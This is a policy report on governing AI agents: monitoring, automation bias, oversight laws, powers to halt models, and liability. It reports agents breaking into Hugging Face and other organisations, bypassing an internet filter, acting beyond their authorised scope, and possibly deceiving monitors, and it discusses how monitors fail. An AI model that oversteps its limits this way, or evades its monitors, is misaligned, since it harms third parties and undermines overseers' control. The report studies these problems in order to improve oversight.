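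Monitoring can also cover less than people assume. When outside researchers looked at the agents OpenAI ran internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, they estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate describes the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was expanding it. Outside tests at OpenAI and Anthropic also found that monitors can fail and that agents may evade them, although METR (2026) judged that defeating Anthropic's monitors would be very hard for current models.

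The review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system shows that what outsiders can check depends on which results they receive. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

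A monitor is a form of control, not a check, when the developer builds it, sets its threshold and receives its alarms. An outside supplier can provide some separation. In February, Apollo Research launched Watcher, which examines a coding agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. According to Inc. Russia, a fast filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised one, which can block them or ask a person to confirm. But the customer still decides who receives the alarms. To turn monitoring into a check, a company could automatically send its most severe alarms to someone outside the team running the agents, such as an embedded evaluator or a board committee. The recipient would also need a copy of the underlying records, since alarms are hard to assess without them.

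Simon Willison, a technology blogger quoted by Inc. Russia, prefers detailed logs of network traffic and conventional tools for analysing them to AI monitors, because a model that suspects another model is watching it may try to deceive the monitor. Network logs would be good for detecting an agent that reaches a forbidden server. They are less useful when an agent misuses access it is supposed to have, so a company probably needs both logs and AI monitors.

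The public can currently judge little of this. Information about automating AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help show whether oversight is keeping pace with that automation. Regulators could start by requiring all large developers to report the figures that Anthropic has chosen to publish.

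### Automation bias

Even when an alarm reaches a person, that person may defer too readily to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it were more likely to miss the event than students who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

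Wrong suggestions from an AI system can lead even experts to make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82 and 46 percent.

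Neither experiment involved AI agents, and reading a transcript differs from reading a scan. But the conditions for supervising agents seem worse, if anything. When a monitor flags almost nothing, supervisors learn to assume that unflagged actions are safe, and they have no separate instruments to check. Experience reduced the bias among the radiologists but didn't remove it, so training alone probably won't solve the problem.

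Employers can measure the bias, however. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A developer could similarly plant harmful actions among the cases its supervisors see and record how many they stop. If the supervisors approve most of the planted actions, the developer should not count their approval as a safeguard.

### Laws that require human oversight

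Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, remain aware of automation bias, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

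The two articles cover information and authority fairly well, but time much less. Neither limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so an employer could give a trained and authorised person ten thousand a day. Making people aware of a bias does not mean that they will resist it. Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not normally cover agents that write code or run experiments inside an AI company.

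Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, objects to such mandates more generally. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He argues that the policies also make matters worse, because a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review this justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

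Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who receive a score or recommendation and then make a decision about somebody. People can still supervise some other activities. A clerk can reliably notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, and an engineer can stop a test that has started contacting strangers' servers. But Green's demand for evidence applies to agents too. A law could require a company that relies on human supervisors to test them with planted cases at the normal workload and show how often they stop a harmful action in time.

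### Agents that refuse to break the law

If people can review only a small share of what agents do, it would help if agents refused to do the worst things. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to spy illegally on a political opponent, as a conscientious civil servant might.

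O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, starting with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Criminal law prohibits kinds of conduct whatever the method, so an agent could apply the rule against breaking into computers to a method that no human had thought of.

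Legality often depends on facts the agent cannot check. Breaking into a client's network is lawful if the client has agreed to it, but an agent may have only its user's word for that. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless to honest security firms, but one that always believed the user would be easy to trick. Laws also conflict between countries, and many have no settled meaning, so a developer would have to decide which laws and interpretations its agents follow, or let the agents make their own rules. Some very harmful acts are also legal.

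A more basic problem is that agents can know a rule and still break it, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Platformer reports that a search of the records found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered alerting humans to the hacking. Developers would therefore need to train agents to obey the law under pressure, and outsiders would need to test whether the training worked. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could also train the refusals out of it.

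## Powers to order corrections, withdrawals and halts

Finding a fault achieves little unless somebody can act on it. A correction order requires a developer to repair a fault, a withdrawal takes a model off the market, and a halt stops people from running or training it. The European Commission gained powers of this kind over general-purpose models in August 2026, and Florida has asked a court to restrain OpenAI. So far this year, though, AI companies themselves have made the main decisions to pause frontier training.

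### The parts of a stop power

If a statute provides only that a regulator "may suspend" a dangerous model, most of the hard questions will have to be answered during an emergency. Its drafters need to settle six things beforehand.

| Part | What the drafters must decide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event allows someone to act, such as an agent entering a stranger's server | Officials have to wait for serious harm, or can stop anything they dislike |
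| Standard of proof | How sure the decision-maker must be | The evidence arrives after the damage |
| Decision-maker | Who gives the order | Each office assumes that another will act |
| Technical means | How the order takes effect, for example by cutting off servers or cancelling access keys | The company receives an order that it cannot carry out |
| Deadline | How soon the company must comply, and when the order lapses | The agents finish first, or a temporary halt becomes permanent |
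| Appeal | Who can overturn the order, and whether the halt continues in the meantime | A mistake stands, or an appeal becomes a way to keep running |

The available technical means limit what an order can achieve. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Suspending a model's registration, as Hadfield proposes, works only on customers who check the register. An order also has to cover the activity rather than one instance of it, or the activity may resume, as OpenAI's tests did after the outage on 4 July.

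### The cost of stopping too much or too little

Stopping a safe system costs its developer revenue, and it can hurt customers more, for instance if a hospital loses software that its night staff rely on. Leaving a dangerous system running costs whatever harm it then does. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous, C the cost of stopping a safe system and H the harm from leaving a dangerous one running. A halt has the lower expected cost when

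p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that a halt costs $10 million a day and that a dangerous system would do $1 billion of damage.

| Length of halt | Cost if the system is safe | Chance of danger above which the halt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $20 million | 2% |
| 14 days | $140 million | 12% |
| 90 days | $900 million | 47% |

These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the halt prevents all the damage. But whenever the cost of a halt grows with its length, a short halt needs less evidence than a long one. A sensible law would let an official stop a system for two days on reasonable suspicion, but require much better evidence to stop it for three months.

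The burden of proof matters too, because the evidence is usually incomplete. In an ordinary civil case, the party bringing a claim has to show that the claim is more likely than not true. A regulator that put the chance of danger at 30 percent would lose under that rule, even though the two-week halt in the example is worthwhile at any chance above 12 percent.

If the developer had to prove safety instead, as a drug company does before selling a medicine, missing evidence would count against the developer, giving it a reason to produce its records. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a permanent ban. A workable compromise would require the authority to show reasonable grounds for a brief halt, and then require the developer to show, before restarting, that it has fixed the particular fault.

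### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers build up in steps:

1. It requests information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
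2. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. It can fine a provider that refuses. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million.

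The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. That standard suits a power to order halts fairly well, because officials do not have to wait for harm. But the earlier steps take time, and Article 93 sets no emergency deadline.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set, whose recipients included developers of the world's most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

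In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face it had not ordered either company to change anything.

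The Commission may not have the authority to do so. Lawyers contest the Act's reach, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), and the Act contains exemptions for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission gains its authority when its remedies are least useful, because a withdrawal cannot undo a break-in and OpenAI never put the main model on the market.

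Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. If the courts accept that this covers internal tests, the Commission could demand safer test environments without waiting for another escape.

### The injunction that Florida seeks

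A court can stop a company even when no regulator has the power to do so. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists the injunction's main terms, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, giving it false human attributes, or offering it to minors in Florida. The law firm's account, dated 9 November, mentions no ruling.

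Because the injunction would cover development as well as sale, it could apply to a model that only OpenAI's staff use, which an EU withdrawal could not. To get it, the state has to persuade the judge, usually by showing that it will probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. Once the injunction was in force, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which would have to satisfy a third party before developing anything new. Bloomberg Law, as cited by La Nación, calls this prior authorisation.

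Florida's request for a ban on training has weaknesses. The state's original complaint concerned deceptive marketing and harm to users, including cases of self-harm and violence. Florida has since added the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian health portal as evidence that OpenAI cannot regulate itself. A judge could find the marketing claims strong and still doubt that they justify a ban. The reported terms also do not define a new model or specify who may approve the safeguards and by what standard.

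The order would bind only one company. OpenAI wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. That position suits OpenAI, but it has some merit because Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations too. Congress could pass a law that applies more widely, and the revised FRONTIER Act includes federal correction orders.

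### Pauses by the companies themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pauses.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
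| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it is confident of additional safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given |

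The September pause followed an incident five days earlier in which an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT rischia lo stop* notes that the announcement went almost unnoticed because OpenAI had put it inside a description of an incident. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

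A company can act faster than any regulator because it sees the evidence first and controls the machines. But it also decides what triggers a pause, how long the pause lasts and what evidence is needed to restart, and nobody outside can appeal its decision to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart once it was confident in its safeguards, which leaves the judgement to OpenAI.

OpenAI has also used its restraint as a defence. It answered Florida's motion by pointing to the September pause. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI cited its slower development and a model it had held back in response. American courts are generally cautious about such arguments, because a defendant that stops voluntarily can start again when the case ends.

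A promise made in advance would be firmer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

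There is a good argument for this, since a cautious company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less cautious ones. But it removes the commitment when the race is closest and companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic's pauses in August show that a company may stop without a pledge, although those pauses covered only part of its work. A law could make voluntary pauses more dependable by requiring companies to tell a regulator why they stopped and to show an outside evaluator their evidence before they restart.

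### Governments that can test but not stop

Most governments have no frontier developer within their borders, and few of them could order one to change a model. For their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues searched official sources in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July. They coded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, noting who had to do what and with what legal force. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

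| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 of 382 (22%) |
| Evaluation provisions in binding law | 6 of 136 |
| Dedicated AI regulators | 9 of 144 public bodies |
| Dedicated AI regulators without enforcement powers | 5 of 9 |
| Jurisdictions with an evaluation body | 11 of 20 |
| Evaluation bodies that can act on what they find | 1, the EU's AI Office |

The EU and Brazil have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. Britain's AI Security Institute has considerable technical ability, but it tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot make the companies change anything.

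Legal texts can misrepresent what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Conversely, the AI Office has strong powers on paper but too few resources, according to work that Schwab and colleagues cite. Their count records at least one provision for each relevant section of a text, so it measures the amount of regulation better than its strength. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which favours the EU. These problems affect the finding about evaluation bodies less, because a statute normally states whether a body can issue orders.

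### Whether evaluators should also enforce

Companies may show more to evaluators who have no power to punish them, and Britain's institute gets its access by agreement. India has applied similar reasoning to incident reports. Its guidelines include plans for a national database that carries no threat of penalty, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a tolerant approach to encourage prompt disclosure. Separating evaluation from enforcement also protects the quality of the judgement. An official who has ordered an expensive halt has a reason to keep finding danger, and evaluators have a reason to soften a bad result if they know it will start a political fight.

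The argument against separating testing from enforcement is that the findings may have no effect. A developer can ignore an advisory institute, answer it late or stop submitting models. The enforcement body may then have to repeat the technical work before it can act, which loses time when a halt is urgent. Voluntary access also tends to be least reliable with the companies that most need inspection.

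American aviation offers a useful compromise by separating investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order an airline to do anything. The Department of Transportation has enforcement powers and must answer the board's recommendations to it within 90 days. An AI evaluator could likewise have a duty to send serious findings to a separate enforcement body, which would have to act or publish its reasons for refusing. If an agent were attacking other people's servers, that body would have to respond within hours. The evaluator would also need a legal right of access, because companies would be less willing to invite it in if its findings could lead to enforcement.

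### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

All these powers work only if a government can still find and control what it wants to stop. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose this ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has called for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. He considers a system of restraint in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. Rival states would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

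Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take only about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore thinks governments must stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. He identifies 15 ways they could lose that chance and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

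| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with chip monitors |
| Training thresholds | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning | Training spread across small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs without human help | | |
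| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some of his assumptions are open to question. He has in mind governments that want a high level of assurance worldwide, and he accepts that his measures are less useful to those that would settle for much less. That is a large concession, because a government that could not find every small group of chips could still order its biggest laboratories to stop. A partial halt might therefore remain possible after a complete global one no longer is.

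He may also be too optimistic about existing models. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help develop a directly harmful successor. Anthropic's agents already do research and engineering on a large scale, so one could reasonably argue that such models already exist. If they do, governments would have to monitor how people run the models as well as restricting training.

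Nobody can say how much time is left, either. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold reduction would take more than six years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher rate.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance. On its own, that reasoning could justify almost any precaution at any time. It is strongest for measures that governments can undo. They can abolish a register of chips if it proves unnecessary, but they cannot easily recover chips that have spread around the world or delete model weights that others have copied.

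His proposal to limit direct chip sales to small buyers has a bigger drawback, because it would make universities and small firms more dependent on a few cloud companies. Tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities seem worthwhile even if the world never needs a global halt. A regulator enforcing an ordinary order against one company also has to know where the model is running.

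## Company liability and insurance

Liability is well suited to AI activity that nobody can list in advance, because victims can sue even when regulators have not learned of a danger and so cannot act on it. A claimant has to connect a company to some harm, but it seldom matters whether anybody had thought of the use that led to it. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers, who know their models best, a reason to look for dangers that no legislator has named.

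Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that California's new AI laws leave open how courts should divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

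### Four kinds of claim

The details vary between countries and American states, but victims of an AI system have four main ways to sue.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where an autonomous agent causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused foreseeable harm | Nobody foresaw the agent's route, and the cause may lie deep in its training |
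| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The system may not count as a product, or nobody may have sold it |
| Responsibility for an agent's acts | Somebody acting for the company caused the harm within the scope of their work | An AI system is not a legal person, and it may have gone beyond its task |
| Computer misuse | The defendant accessed a computer without permission, usually knowingly or intentionally | No human being may have intended the break-in |

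In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Courts generally consider whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the exact route matters less. This is relevant because nobody at OpenAI is likely to have foreseen how its agents would come to attack Hugging Face. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die chooses the sides and can work out how often a bad run will occur, even though it doesn't choose which number comes up. On this view, Hugging Face would need to show only that agents practising break-ins might well break into a stranger's servers.

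Causation is often harder to prove. The claimant has to show that proper care would have prevented the harm, which may mean finding one bad decision among thousands in the developer's own records. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the July breach would be unusually helpful evidence, although American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that frontier developers' duty of care should include documenting their safety practices and disclosing them for independent scrutiny. Claimants would then have something to compare the company's conduct with.

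Product liability focuses on the product, and in its strict form the maker can owe compensation even if it took care. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside these rules. American courts have begun to move away from this view. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot, a federal judge let product claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

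These rules would do little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI never put the main model on the market. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees has the advantage that the victim does not have to prove the employer did anything wrong. But an AI agent cannot be an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy and then decide what the agent's job was. Employers usually escape liability when an employee acts for their own purposes, and the July agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope.

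A company that sells an AI tool can be its customers' agent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the court in Mobley v. Workday allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, acted as the agent of the employers using it. The ruling means that a vendor may have to defend claims from people who never dealt with it, though the court did not decide whether the software discriminated.

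### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI system concerns a small refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused Moffatt's application because its policy, explained on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel.

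In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated an inaccurate statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

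Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so that defence failed too. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of a website against another.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided it, and the facts were simple. Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, the airline admitted that the words were misleading, and only one company was involved. An agent that damages a stranger's computer through a long series of actions raises questions about causation and scope that the tribunal did not have to consider.

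### The LASST suit

Those questions are now before a court in San Francisco. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. LASST wants an order that bars OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission and requires the company to change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". As of early December, the press had reported no ruling.

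LASST has to show that it can sue over an attack on another organisation's servers. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Hugging Face, whose servers were attacked, is not involved in the case. LASST therefore alleges a breach of California's anti-hacking law but relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law for its right to sue. That law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. This argument has some support from a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court, which held that staff time an organisation spends countering an unlawful practice can count as such a loss.

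The other difficulty is that the anti-hacking law generally requires a person to have accessed a computer knowingly and without permission, and OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. LASST points instead to what people at the company did beforehand, alleging that they disabled the classifiers that restrict harmful cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. If true, this would be good evidence of carelessness, but a court might still conclude that nobody at OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's servers.

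California's attorney general and another group of non-profits have avoided some of this difficulty by alleging a public nuisance, or harm to the public at large. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the non-profits have sued five developers to stop them from developing more advanced models. Such broad claims don't require proof of who intended a particular break-in, but they would leave a judge to make industry-wide decisions that legislators normally make.

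### Hilbert's five layers

Ayres and Balkin explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a company acting through AI systems might escape the many legal rules that depend on what somebody intended, because these systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to solve this problem without making the AI itself a defendant.

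Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, looks for human decisions at five layers of an AI system's life cycle. OpenAI controlled all five layers in July.

| Layer | The human decision | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The agents had to score well on a hacking test |
| Training and alignment | Which data, design and feedback shape its behaviour | OpenAI had trained some agents to work together |
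| Deployment | Where it runs, for whom and with what safeguards | OpenAI left some safeguards off |
| Use | What the user tells it to do | OpenAI's staff gave each agent a program to attack |
| Continuing care | How people watch for harm and respond | OpenAI's leaders let the tests resume without knowing about the message board |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the decision was the party's own, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. The more specifically somebody intended the result, the greater their responsibility. A user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime may therefore bear more responsibility than the developer, unless the developer's safeguards were inadequate.

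Hilbert argues that what current systems do can always be traced to human decisions, because even when one model trains another, a person set the first objective. That is probably right, but one could trace almost any accident to some earlier human decision, so foreseeability still has to determine which decisions count. The layers are most useful as a checklist to keep a company from discussing only the last one.

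They also do not determine anybody's share. Suppose one company supplies data, a second trains a model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth sells it to a user who is harmed. Hilbert admits that proving each contribution would be difficult and suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Under Superfund, if nobody can divide the harm, one polluter may have to pay the whole bill and can then pursue the others for their shares. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he would presume that the company was at fault for harm from an opaque model unless it could show adequate care.

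Company liability and insurance may not be enough when agents from many companies deal with one another. Srinivasan (2026) observes that most liability rules assume one developer, one deployer and one user. If one company's purchasing agent misleads another company's sales agent, which then passes the error to a third company's agent, each company could still have behaved reasonably.

### Gervais and Nay on intent

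Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, point out that courts have never been able to look inside anybody's mind. Judges infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. American statutes also recognise contracts that software makes without human review, because the decision to use the software for business supplies the necessary intent.

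Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people and companies behind the system. They suggest five factors:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- whether anybody can explain its behaviour;
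- whether it worked in a risky setting or with vulnerable people.

Their evidence on persistence comes from their own experiments. Over 50 trials in which one thing after another went wrong, the agents never drifted from their original goal, and some switched programming languages to get around an obstacle. This supports the claim that agents can behave purposefully, but it doesn't show when a company should pay. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* cautions that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

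Under this approach, a court in a case like LASST's could attribute to OpenAI the July agents' knowledge that they were out of scope, and might then find that OpenAI had accessed the servers knowingly. But a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would then look just as guilty as a reckless one. Gervais and Nay reduce this danger by applying the factors separately to each area of law, so conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

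They reject making the AI a legal person instead. Nobody can deter or shame an AI system, and it has no money of its own, so its developer or operator would have to make any payment anyway. Personhood might also help those companies shift blame. The animal law behind the canine framework likewise makes keepers pay, and nobody has to decide what the animals intended.

### Contracts that move the cost to customers

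Companies can use contracts to shift the cost of a victim's claim among themselves, whatever a court decides. A vendor may limit what it owes a customer, refuse to guarantee that its system is accurate, or require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues (an indemnity).

Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI assistant, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The assistant makes an error, and the hospital has to pay patients $5 million in compensation. The hospital recovers $200,000 from the vendor and bears the other $4.8 million, even if the fault lay in training that it could not inspect. Under AB 316, a Californian hospital could not defend itself against the patients' claims by arguing that the AI had acted on its own, however little the hospital knew about the model. The patients could still sue the vendor, because the contract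 does not bind them, but if the hospital had agreed to indemnify the vendor, it might then have to repay the vendor's losses.

Moving the cost to customers makes sense when they are better able to prevent the harm. An article in Lawfare argues that users should be more responsible the better they can judge the risk, so a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite clear warnings should not put all the blame on the developer. The think tank interface would move liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. It cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which does something similar for self-driving cars.

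Contracts tend to place liability on the party with less bargaining power, and a hospital cannot easily negotiate with one of a handful of frontier developers. Legislators could make an indemnity or a liability limit unenforceable when only the vendor could have prevented the harm. Customers would probably pay somewhat higher prices, but the vendor would have a reason to fix the fault.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

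A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a firm with $2 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in harm, and that a $50 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Society would save, on average,

(1% − 0.2%) × $20 billion = $160 million

which is more than three times what the precaution costs. But the firm can lose only $2 billion, so it would save

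(1% − 0.2%) × $2 billion = $16 million

and it declines to spend the $50 million. It would buy the precaution only if it stood to lose more than $50 million ÷ 0.8%, or $6.25 billion.

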